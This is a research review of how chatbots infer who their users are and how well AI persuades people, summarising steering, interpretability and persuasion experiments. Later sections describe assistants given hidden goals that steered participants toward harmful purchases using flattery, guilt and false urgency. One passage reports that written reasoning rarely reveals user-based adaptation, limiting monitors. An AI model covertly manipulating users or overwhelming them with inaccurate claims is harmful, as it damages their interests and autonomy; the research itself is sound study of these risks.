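Holmov and colleagues developed a single method for reading and steering a model's picture of the user. One copy of the model processes the conversation, and a second copy receives only a question about the user and a summary of 128 numbers computed from the first copy's activations. Training adjusts the summary until the second copy gives the same answers as a copy that has processed the conversation. In Llama 3.1 8B, editing this summary changed the model's answers about the user to the intended value 78% of the time, compared with 21% for ordinary steering and 13% for random changes.

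However, the same edits changed 37% of the answers about other traits. If steering a chatbot towards "female" also lowers its estimate of the user's income, a change in its advice may have little to do with gender. When steering, Chen and colleagues had assumed that the traits were independent.

### Defaults and changes of mind

A model must rely on defaults when a user has revealed nothing. Holmov and colleagues averaged their summaries over many conversations and used probes to read the default user's traits from the result. In all three of their models, the default user was male, European, middle-income and apolitical, though the probes gave confident readings only for his harmless intent. The finding depends on the method. Choi and colleagues reported that when they asked Llama 3.1 models for a story about the user, the main character was almost always female and the default country was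 the United States. Both teams studied Llama 3.1 8B, so it is too early to say that chatbots in general treat users as men by default.

Models can revise their picture of the user quickly. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?*, a small study of Llama 3.2-3B, found that the model's representation of the user's age changed at once when it was told that someone else had taken over the conversation. When the user changed abruptly without saying so, the representation took one or two turns to change. Such quick revision is to be expected from software that processes the whole conversation before each reply. Without new evidence, the picture seems to last. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti could still read a trait more than five turns after the user had stated it, with little loss of accuracy. Users can therefore correct a mistake by mentioning the facts, but only if they know about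 the mistake. The Llama study also found that the model's replies often didn't reflect the age it represented, so some of what a probe finds may have little effect on users.

A user's apparent expertise can also affect the answers. One TalkTuner participant found that changing the settings for education or socioeconomic status made the answers much shorter. A shorter answer might suit a beginner, but it might also leave out what they most need to know.

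### What newer models infer

Writing can reveal a good deal about its author even when the author doesn't state a name or job. *Language Models Model Us*, a project from the winter of 2023–24, found that GPT-3.5-turbo could accurately infer demographic facts about people from their essays. Newer models can sometimes recognise a particular author by style.

Anthropic has looked at such inferences inside its own models. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. The training rewards descriptions that allow a better reconstruction, so nobody has to list the traits in advance. In Claude models up to Opus 4.6, the descriptions mentioned traits such as the user's gender or occupation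 when the context gave clues to them.

The method helped explain why an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case it replied in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that it had inferred from weak clues that the user's first language was Russian. The message mentioned vodka, but the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed this to champagne. They eventually traced the problem to faulty training data that paired prompts translated into English with replies still in the original language. The descriptions can contain invented details, so the researchers check them by other means.

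Sometimes a model is told who the user is. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, includes a logged-in user's email address in the text the model reads. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues used this in *user awareness in frontier models* to present Claude with 280 identities, including well-known AI researchers, other celebrities and ordinary Americans. Given a name and profession, Claude Sonnet 4.6 could recall specific achievements of 61% to 71% of the famous people.

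The researchers then gave the models tasks in which the user's identity should not matter. In one, Claude Sonnet 5 chose what to do in an ethical dilemma and estimated how likely it was to actually act that way. Its estimate averaged 1.4 percentage points lower with well-known AI figures than with ordinary users, and 5 points lower with Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic. Her identity also lowered the estimates of 22 of the 24 models the researchers compared, which came from six model families.

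These effects are small, and few users are famous AI researchers. The more general lesson is that monitoring a chatbot's written reasoning would reveal little about how it adapts to its users. In the main experiments, a judge found an explicit mention of who the user was in only 118 of 14,066 samples of the models' reasoning, or 0.8%.

### From changed answers to changed people

A steering experiment counts as a success if the answer changes in the expected direction, whether or not the change is good for the user. The same representation of a user as short of money could lead a chatbot to list the cheapest flights first or to deny that direct flights exist. Such a user may be glad of the first answer but not the second.

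For the woman thinking of leaving her job, a probe might show that the model represents her as tired and short of money, and steering might show that this representation makes the model more likely to advise her to stay. Neither method would show whether she follows the advice. Tailoring could even make a chatbot less persuasive if its picture of the user is wrong. For example, the man whom TalkTuner's chatbot mistook for a woman had no use for its advice about dresses.

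## Experiments on whether knowing the user makes AI more persuasive

The cleanest way to test whether a user model makes a chatbot more persuasive is to randomly assign people to two groups, give the chatbot the same task with both, and tell it about the people in only one. This comparison was rare for a long time. Only one of the experiments in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) explicitly used personalisation. Two studies from 2025 have since dominated the argument, and they seem to disagree. One is known for an 81% rise in the odds of persuasion, while the other found an average gain of less than half a percentage point.

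### Debates with GPT-4

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people in the United States take part in short written debates. Each participant first gave their gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Software then paired them with another participant or with OpenAI's GPT-4, chose a question such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms, and assigned them a side. The two sides wrote opening arguments, rebuttals and conclusions in about ten minutes. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

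The experiment varied whether the opponent was a human or GPT-4, whether the opponent saw the participant's six answers, and whether the topic was one on which people tend to hold weak, moderate or strong opinions. This 2 × 2 × 3 design has twelve combinations, with 50 debates in each. When GPT-4 received the answers, it was instructed to use them to make its arguments more convincing to that participant.

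Each main result is the change in the odds that a participant ended up agreeing more with the opponent's side, relative to people who debated a human who had no information about them. The 95% confidence interval is the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data.

| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal information | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
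| GPT-4 without it | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| Human with personal information | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

The 81.2% therefore combines the effects of two changes, replacing a human with GPT-4 and providing information about the user. It is also the source of the widely quoted 64.4%, because odds of 1.812 to 1 correspond to a probability of 1.812/2.812. That is how often personalised GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human, excluding cases where the two were equally persuasive.

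Comparing the first two rows isolates the effect of the information. Dividing 1.812 by 1.219 gives about 1.49, a 49% rise in the odds. The original article reported this difference as statistically significant (P = 0.04). Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues reported in *Author Correction* (September 2026) that this was a calculation error. The corrected rise is 48.7%, with an interval from −2.9% to +127.6% and a P value of 0.07. If the information made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time. The data are compatible with no benefit from the information and with a doubling of the odds. Salvi and colleagues advise caution in crediting personalisation for GPT-4's advantage over humans.

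Public accounts encouraged a stronger reading from the start. EPFL's *AI's new power of persuasion*, a university news story about an earlier version of the study with 820 people, gave the figure as 81.7% and correctly named human opponents as the comparison. But it also quoted Robert West, one of the researchers, calling the result "Cambridge Analytica on steroids", a reference to the firm that claimed to target voters using their Facebook data. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots*, a 2026 paper, cites the 81.2% as evidence that chatbots can tailor their influence to individuals, but doesn't say what the figure is relative to, so a reader could easily mistake it for the effect of the personal information.

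The debates also don't show how GPT-4 used the information. Its style was much the same whether or not it had the information. Salvi and colleagues suspect that it chose different issues to raise, but did not test this. The debate format may also have affected the results. In every group except the one facing personalised GPT-4, participants tended to move towards the side they had been told to argue. Personalised GPT-4 may have done well partly by counteracting this tendency, which a chatbot would not need to do when someone asks it a question.

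### A much larger test in Britain

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants talked for an average of nine minutes with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a set position on one of 707 political issues. The control group had no persuasive conversation. The researchers measured agreement with the position on a scale from 0 to 100.

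The team personalised the chatbot in three ways. The simplest was to add the participant's initial rating, and their written explanation of it, to the model's instructions. Another was to train models on earlier conversations together with these details and nine facts about each person, such as age and party affiliation. The last was to use the same details in a reward model, a second model that scores several possible replies so that the chatbot can send the one most likely to persuade.

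Averaged over all methods and experiments, personalisation added 0.43 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.22 to 0.64. Without it, conversations moved opinion by 8.5 points, so knowing the user made the chatbots about 5% more persuasive. No method added more than 1 point in any experiment. The sample was large enough to show that the gain is probably real, and also that it is small. Several other changes had larger effects:

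| Change | Average gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Any of the three kinds of personalisation | 0.43 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, in commercial models | 0.63 |
| Ten times as much computing power in pretraining (estimated from the trend) | 1.59 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence, compared with a basic instruction to persuade | 2.29 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, in open models | 2.32 |
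| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 |

The table supports some contrasts better than others. The reward model helped open models a great deal, but its effect on commercial models was only slightly larger than that of personalisation. Training for persuasion also overlaps with adapting to the user. Even the ordinary reward model, which had no profile of the participant, scored the next reply based on the whole conversation. If someone had just written that a policy would cost too much, it could give a higher score to a reply about costs. "Personalisation" in this study therefore means what a profile adds to a system that already responds to what the person says.

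### More claims, less accuracy

The most persuasive of eight instructions was to provide facts and evidence. It produced an average shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Some techniques designed around the listener's psychology did worse than the basic instruction, including moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's values.

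Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 more points of persuasion. Differences in the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion across all conditions. This is strong evidence that the two are linked, but weaker evidence that adding claims makes a reply more persuasive, because the number of claims was not randomly assigned. The researchers randomly assigned the instructions, and an instruction to use evidence may change other things about a reply.

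Accuracy fell as the number of claims rose. When told to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and a fact-checking model rated 62% of them accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than 10, and 78% were rated accurate. The errors do not seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

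A chatbot that makes 25 claims in nine minutes makes one every 22 seconds, which is too fast for anyone to check them, even if they are checkable in principle. It can overwhelm a person's judgment this way without knowing anything about them.

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated what would happen if a persuader combined the most effective settings they had tested. Opinions would shift by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. The chatbot would make about 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate.

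Part of the effect lasted at least a month. Two rounds of conversations with GPT-4o initially shifted views by 8.80 and 8.99 points, of which 3.17 and 3.75 points remained after a month. A single 200-word message from the same model initially shifted views by 6.05 points, of which 3.00 remained. The conversations were clearly more persuasive at first, but their lead had almost disappeared a month later. These figures cover conversations in general and do not show whether tailoring makes a change of mind last longer.

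### Three experiments from 2026

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) tested what happens when a system has the wrong picture of someone, which neither of these studies did. It used appeals for donations to cancer charities. Participants in the United States saw six short posts for different charities, designed to look like posts on X. Humans wrote half of the posts and GPT-4.5 wrote the other half. Some were generic, some were written for the participant's age group, gender, politics and religiosity, and some were written for the wrong sort of person. For example, an older, religious, right-leaning man might see an appeal written for a young, secular, left-leaning woman. Participants then divided a ten-cent bonus between themselves and the charities.

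In the first experiment, with 658 people, correctly tailored posts raised no more money than generic ones, and wrongly tailored posts raised less. In the second, with 642 people, correctly tailored posts received an average of 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for generic posts and 11.0% for wrongly tailored ones. The gain from correct tailoring was statistically significant, but it was only about a quarter of a cent per post.

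It is also unclear whether the AI's tailoring produced this gain. The 13.7% figure combines human and AI posts, and the second experiment reused the AI posts from the first, in which tailoring had brought no significant gain. The human posts came from new writers, who wrote their tailored posts for people like themselves. Participants in the second experiment rated the AI's tailored and generic posts almost equally persuasive, at 4.93 and 4.94 out of 7, but gave its wrongly tailored posts only 4.55. The clearest finding for the AI posts is that tailoring them to an inaccurate user model makes them less persuasive, while accurate tailoring may add little to a good generic appeal.

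Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, studied chatbots that explain things in terms of the user's work, studies or hobbies. They asked 407 people in Britain to imagine a city planning a new flood barrier. In this scenario, experts recommended setting money aside for risks, and participants decided whether to approve this budget. Participants then talked with an assistant based on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. The assistant used the same arguments with everyone, but the experiment varied whether its tone was neutral or warm and whether its explanations referred to the participant's background.

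The plain, neutral assistant was the most persuasive. Tailoring alone made it less persuasive by about 7 points on a 100-point scale of confidence in the experts, and warmth alone reduced its persuasiveness by a similar amount. An assistant with both features was about as persuasive as the plain one. Yazan and colleagues suggest that references to someone's background fit a warm style but seem out of place in a neutral one. Alternatively, analogies may have diluted the arguments, since tailored answers were about 21 words longer and the extra words were not about the budget. Tailoring and warmth also made the answers easier to read, so the experiment cannot fully separate these explanations.

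Neither feature detectably changed people's decisions. In every group, 54% to 60% of those who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation. Because every participant talked to an assistant, the experiment can't rule out that some would have changed their minds anyway after reconsidering. But only 9.5% of those who had first rejected the budget later approved it, so most of the changes were toward the assistant's position.

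The study also tested a common explanation of how personalisation might work, which is that people trust a system that seems to know them and therefore follow its advice. Participants who considered the assistant more competent were more likely to side with it, but neither tailoring nor warmth made it seem more competent or trustworthy. (Participants rated their trust after making their decision, so siding with the assistant may have raised their trust instead of the other way round.)

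Some systems could also adapt to signals that users do not know they are giving. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people wore a virtual-reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. Each had four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against opinions they held. In two of these, the chatbot received the measurements and instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone. Halfway through the session, the researchers told participants that the chatbot could read these signals.

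Before participants were told, they rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the signals and 2.33 when it did not. Over the whole session, their opinions shifted 0.57 points further on a seven-point scale when the chatbot had the signals. People moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the signals and 12 of 46 without them. After participants were told, the gap in rated persuasiveness narrowed to 0.33 points. There was no clear evidence that the effect on opinions changed, though a study this small could easily miss such a change.

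This is the largest apparent benefit of a user model in any of the 2026 experiments, but it may not come from knowing the user. When Wei and colleagues removed the measurements, they also removed the instructions to infer the person's state and adapt to it. With both in place, the chatbot asked fewer questions and made more direct assertions, which may be more persuasive regardless of the user's state. An earlier check showed that the replies visibly adapted to emotion only when the chatbot had both the measurements and the instructions, but it did not show that the chatbot read anyone's emotions correctly. An experiment could test whether accuracy matters by giving the chatbot another person's measurements, as Caffier and colleagues gave people posts meant for someone else.

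### How far the two main results conflict

The two studies from 2025 conflict less than their best-known figures suggest. A gain of 0.43 points on a 100-point scale would raise the odds by only a few per cent, and the corrected interval for the debates includes a gain of that size. The estimate from the debates is too imprecise to contradict the larger study.

Statistically significant effects found in small samples also tend to be overestimates. The comparison between GPT-4 with and without personal information involved 300 debates, 150 of each kind. Given the width of the interval, only a rise of more than about 53% in the odds would have been statistically significant. If the true rise were 5%, the study would usually have found nothing significant, and any significant rise it found would have been at least ten times the true one. The headset study's shift of 0.57 points may also be an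 overestimate, because only a shift above about half a point would have been significant. The reported shift is 9.5% of the scale's range, about 22 times the average gain in the British experiments.

Results from other teams fit this pattern, though none of their experiments repeated the debates with a larger sample. Yazan and colleagues describe work by Lin and others in which an after-the-fact analysis suggested that personalisation was the most effective strategy. When the team ran another experiment that included a group without personalisation, they found no significant difference.

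Studies disagree partly because they use different comparisons. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, by Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), is often cited as evidence that tailoring works, but one of its experiments compared messages that suited the reader's politics with messages that suited the other side. More liberal participants were willing to give more to politicians whose AI-written messages were liberal instead of conservative, by about $2 out of $100 for each standard deviation of liberalism. Caffier and colleagues found that their AI posts differed in persuasiveness only when the tailoring was wrong. Comparing matching with mismatching messages can therefore seem to show a benefit from knowing the user when it mostly measures how much wrong tailoring reduces persuasion.

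### Are demographic details simply weak clues?

Even with a perfect user model, personalisation can only help if people differ in which arguments persuade them most. Suppose an argument about cost moves Ann by 10 points and Ben by 8, while an argument about fairness moves Ann by 8 and Ben by 10. Giving both people the same argument produces an average shift of 9 points, and giving each person the more persuasive one produces 10. Hackenburg and colleagues interpret the small gain they found as a sign that people differ only a little in what persuades them.

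A competing view is that researchers have been using the wrong information, since a person's age and party may be poor guides to which argument will persuade them. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024), Hackenburg and Helen Margetts had GPT-4 tailor political messages to people's attributes and found these messages no more persuasive than untailored ones. Teeny and Matz objected that demographic tailoring should not help when people care little about those traits, and that it would be better to use personality or moral values. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agreed that their result did not rule out an effect, and said it might be a lower limit on what such systems can do.

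Researchers have since tested richer information, and so far it has helped only a little. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) cites experiments in which AI-written political advertisements worked better when they matched the reader's personality, but the effects were small. The British experiments gave models the participant's own explanation of their view on the issue under discussion, which is more specific than personality. The gain stayed below 1 point, even though one would expect this explanation to be among the most useful things a persuader could know. Demographics may well be weak clues, but that does not explain this result.

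How a system uses information about the user may matter more than how much it has. In the flood-barrier study, tailoring changed the wording but not the arguments. A chatbot that explains flood risk to an accountant through an analogy with auditing, for example, has used its user model, but not to find a better argument. Yazan and colleagues contrast this approach with an earlier experiment in which explanations addressed the criteria that users cared about. Those explanations raised agreement with an AI's advice in two of three tasks.

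### Does a conversation already reveal what matters?

A chatbot without a profile of the user can still get a good deal of information from the conversation. If a participant writes that she opposes a tax because her parents run a small shop, the model has her main objection and a fact about her family. The probing studies suggest it may also infer her age or class from her wording. Researchers supplied no profiles for the "unpersonalised" group in these experiments, but the model may have inferred things about those participants anyway, which would make a profile look less useful than it is.

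This could explain part of the small gain in the British experiments, where people could write freely. It cannot explain why tailoring also failed to help in Hackenburg and Margetts's earlier study, because its participants read a fixed message and revealed nothing to the model while reading it. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025) also found that neither tailored messages nor interactive conversations clearly outperformed a single generic message.

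No experiment described here has tested the explanation directly. One way would be to use steering to stop a model from acting on what it infers about the user, while letting it respond normally to the content of her messages. If this made the model less persuasive, those inferences would have been contributing to its persuasiveness.

### Feeling understood and changing one's mind

The best-supported explanation is that people may find a tailored message relevant or impressive without changing their minds. Several experiments measured both how people judged the message and whether it persuaded them. In the flood-barrier study, people noticed when the assistant referred to their background, but the neutral version persuaded them less when it did so. In the headset study, one participant said the chatbot's points were quite valid but had not changed their strongly held view.

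Ratings can also miss an effect on behaviour. In the second donation experiment, tailored posts received more money overall, although people rated the AI's tailored and generic posts equally persuasive. Studies that measure only how convincing a message seems therefore cannot settle the dispute either way.

### A few minutes of politics

Most of these experiments lasted minutes and dealt with politics or an invented problem. After months of conversation, a chatbot might have information quite different from six demographic facts or a paragraph about a policy, such as which friends the user trusts and when she tends to give in. She might also have come to rely on its advice.

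*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind trial, is the closest test so far. In it, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot received summaries of their earlier conversations, another's received a profile from a long survey about their lives and personality, and a third group's received neither. People in the first two groups clearly noticed the personalisation, but after the first day they reported being less inclined to take the chatbot's advice than the third group, by 0.34 and 0.39 points. The gap narrowed by the end, but the personalised chatbots did not overtake the plain one.

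Knowledge of the user cannot explain the first day's result for the group with conversation summaries, because there were no earlier conversations to summarise. The chatbot already had instructions to personalise its answers, and Akbulut and colleagues think these may account for the difference. Telling a model to adapt can change how it talks even when it has nothing to adapt to, as in the headset study.

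Five days is still far shorter than the months over which people use these products. The chatbot in this trial was also giving advice, with no position to promote. None of these experiments tested the case that worries people most, in which a system has gathered information about someone over a long time and is working towards a goal they do not share. For the woman deciding whether to leave her job, a trial would have to compare a recruitment firm's chatbot that could draw on months of her conversations with one that could not, and then record whether she left.

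## Experiments on AI systems told to change minds or choices

In the British experiments of 2025, the chatbots were all told to argue for a set position, and they moved people's opinions almost as far without a profile of the user as with one. Other experiments have tested how much a system with such a goal can achieve, by comparing AI with skilled human persuaders and by giving it aims that users did not know about.

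### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a partner for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The partner was either a person or one of several leading models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and the researchers did not tell participants which. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

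The researchers tried hard to find good human persuaders. They ran a knockout tournament among 1,154 online workers and invited roughly the best tenth to compete against the AI. They also recruited 56 competitive debaters, all of whom had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition and four of whom were world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The last group were canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

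| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

When the researchers estimated each online worker's and debater's effect separately, even the best person's effect was 4 points below the AI's average.

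Forty-three of the debaters then had two four-hour coaching sessions. They could practise against the AI, read its instructions, see how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted opinion, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about 54% more checkable claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1 point, which could be due to chance. The AI was still 4.1 points more persuasive than they were.

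The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when its replies were made shorter and slower. In the first experiment, the AI had written 294 words per reply in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. The researchers therefore held one version of the AI to about 51 words and 92 seconds per reply. The estimated difference between this version and the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to +1.6.

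### Volume of information or insight into the listener

This result suggests that the AI won by supplying more information, not by understanding people better. At full speed it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when slowed. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasiveness. The number of accurate claims alone predicted persuasiveness less well. Listeners who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied.

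The participants' ratings also suggest that information mattered more than rapport. When the AI was slowed, participants rated its arguments and how much they had learned about 12 points lower out of 100, but rated how well it had understood them only about 7 points lower. In 71% of the conversations with human persuaders, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, their partner's values or careful listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones.

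However, the number of claims cannot be the whole explanation. The figures for coaching imply that the debaters went from about three claims per conversation to between four and five. The slowed AI made about 12 but was no more persuasive than the debaters, so each of their claims may have been more persuasive, perhaps because they chose better ones. The researchers also did not randomly assign the number of claims, and they changed the AI's speed and length together, so the effects of speed and length cannot be separated.

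Hackenburg and colleagues suggest several reasons why making more claims might be more persuasive. Each claim might add a little, or a long list might simply make a case look strong. More claims might also raise the chance of including one that matters to the particular listener. Suppose, with invented numbers, that any given claim has a 10% chance of changing a listener's mind. A persuader who makes five claims at random has a 41% chance of including at least one that would (1 − 0.9⁵). With 12 claims the chance is 72%, and with 37 it is 98%. A persuader who can make 37 claims therefore has little need to know the listener well enough to pick the right one first. If this explanation is right, making many claims can substitute for a user model, which would help explain why profiles added so little in the earlier experiments.

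The fourth experiment tested whether the AI could also persuade people to give money. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any of it to Save the Children after talking with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 professional canvassers, whose firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity in earlier years. Claude had instructions to explain concretely what a donation achieves. Compared with a control conversation, Claude raised the average gift by 21.3 pence, more than three times the canvassers' 6.6 pence. Participants also rated Claude as more empathetic than the canvassers, though people who have just been convinced may rate whoever convinced them highly on everything. The canvassers may do better in person, where they can use their voice and manner.

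### When the goal is hidden

The same persuasive ability can help or harm the listener. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people in the United States took a ten-question quiz while chatting with a partner, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human who could earn a bonus for persuading them. On each question, the partner was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Claude got people to follow its advice more often than the humans did in both cases. Its advice raised people's scores and earnings when it argued for right answers and lowered them when it argued for wrong ones. The researchers had told the quiz takers that their partner's input might not be helpful, but this general warning was not enough to protect them.

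*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested assistants that pretended to be on the user's side. Each of the 233 participants considered three imaginary situations. These involved either purchases, such as choosing a fitness tracker, or emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones. For the fitness tracker, the harmful options were a product that showed signs of an online scam, one that exceeded the user's budget, and a cheap one with ongoing subscription fees.

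Participants rated the options, talked for at least ten turns with one of three assistants based on GPT-4o, and rated the options again. The first assistant was neutral and tried to help. The second had a hidden goal, written as a points system that gave it 100 points if the user chose a particular harmful option, 50 for another harmful one and none for the good one. The third had the same goal and a list of manipulative tactics, such as flattery, guilt and false urgency.

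| Assistant | Harmful switches, purchases | Harmful switches, emotional problems |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Hidden goal | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Hidden goal and list of tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

(The paper's abstract gives different figures for purchases from its results section, which the table follows.)

A "harmful switch" here includes moving from one harmful option to another, so the table does not show how many people the assistants talked out of a good choice. The ratings are easier to interpret. For purchases, the average rating of the good option rose from 6.2 to 7.2 out of 10 with the neutral assistant, but fell from 6.4 to 5.8 with the second assistant and from 6.5 to 5.2 with the third.

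Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden goal is enough to cause harm without sophisticated tactics, but their experiment does not quite isolate the goal. Both manipulative assistants also had instructions to reason about the user's beliefs, emotions and vulnerabilities before replying, and these instructions may have contributed to the effect. All three assistants received the participant's personality traits, so the study cannot show what that information added. GPT-4o may also have used many of the listed tactics without having the list.

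Few participants seemed to notice the influence. Among those making purchases with the second assistant, 87% called it helpful and only 13% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 29% of those whose assistant had the list of tactics. The tactics made the influence easier to spot but did not clearly make it stronger. However, no participants spent their own money, and people may give up a preference more readily when nothing depends on it.

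### How often manipulative tactics appear, and whether they work

Google DeepMind's study of harmful manipulation involved 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, and measured attempts at manipulation separately from their results. Participants discussed public policy, investments or food supplements with Gemini 3 Pro, or read one-sided information cards. One version of the model had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics. The other had the same kind of goal, but had instructions not to deceive people or invent misinformation.

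In the policy conversations, another model checked replies for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and attacks on other groups. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the version told to manipulate. The tactics also appeared in 8.8% of replies from the version given only a goal, which had no instructions to use them.

On policy, both versions changed more minds and won more support for petitions than the cards did, but their results did not differ significantly, even though one used the tactics more than three times as often. On the other topics, the version told to manipulate had a larger effect on two of the eight outcomes. It strengthened more people's existing views about investments and reversed more people's preferences between supplements. Akbulut and colleagues counted tactics only in the policy conversations, so they could not check whether more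 frequent manipulation caused those differences.

Some tactics may backfire. People changed their views less often in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more often where it disparaged other groups or made the user doubt their surroundings. These are correlations, and the model may have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting. A company could therefore remove the most obvious tactics from a chatbot without making it much less effective at pursuing a hidden goal.

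The results also varied by topic and country, so a single figure for how manipulative a model is would hide most of the variation. The model had the most influence on investments, where it persuaded more people to stake a real bonus on their chosen strategy, and the least on supplements. The supplement cards used for comparison were unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like reviews from other users, so it was harder for the model to outperform them. Results from India differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. On policy and health, participants in India were more likely to act on their final view, although the model strengthened their existing views less often.

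### Experts who followed a coin flip

In October 2026, Anthropic published *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a study in which Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested people who should be hard to sway on their own subject. Fifty professionals in causal inference, the statistics of working out what causes what, used Claude Code to analyse data from a fictional farming cooperative. They had to estimate how much an advisory programme had helped farms, then recommend whether to expand or end it.

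The analysis involved four choices with two defensible options each. Turner's *AI advice and expert judgment* (2026) gives the example of whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent. For each choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour, and the analysts did not know this. The agent made the best honest case for its option. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German news report, the agent was also told to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

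The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it had no influence. They were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative. Indifference may explain some of this, since it is reasonable to accept a colleague's suggestion when both options are sound. But analysts who had already taken a side were also 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent disagreed with them than if it agreed.

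The agent's direct influence on the final recommendation is less certain. Its assigned preference on that question shifted recommendations by 17 points, which was not statistically significant. Its influence on the earlier choices may have mattered more. In an exploratory analysis, its assigned preferences for the four technical choices alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. An agent can therefore help decide a policy question by influencing how someone measures the result, even if it says little about the question itself.

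Afterwards, more than half of the analysts rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. Their explanations were therefore a poor guide to who had influenced the analysis. The analysts were not necessarily hiding anything, since people often adopt a good argument and forget where they heard it.

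Much of this was persuasion, because the agent gave the analysts honest reasons. Their autonomy is harder to assess, since they seemed to endorse choices that had largely been determined by coin flips. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that the agent had clear benefits. It reports serious flaws in 6% of the analyses done with AI and 55% of those done without, with median working times of 65 and 90 minutes. The coin flips decided only what the agent favoured, so they support the main result but not this comparison. Still, someone could reasonably accept more influence from a tool that prevents serious mistakes.

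The coin flips also made the experiment safer than ordinary use in one respect. Different analysts' agents favoured different options, so the agents did not push everyone the same way. If thousands of analysts used a model that always preferred the same method, their results would tend to agree. IT之家 reports the researchers' warning that readers could mistake this agreement for independent confirmation.

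### Arguing back

Users can resist a persuader by objecting, but they seem to object less when they think they are talking to a machine. In studies that Tomaino (2026) describes in *From People to Prompts*, participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, with instructions to argue against the participant's initial view. Some participants believed that their partner was a chatbot, and others believed that it was another participant. Those who believed it was a chatbot argued back less and were more persuaded.

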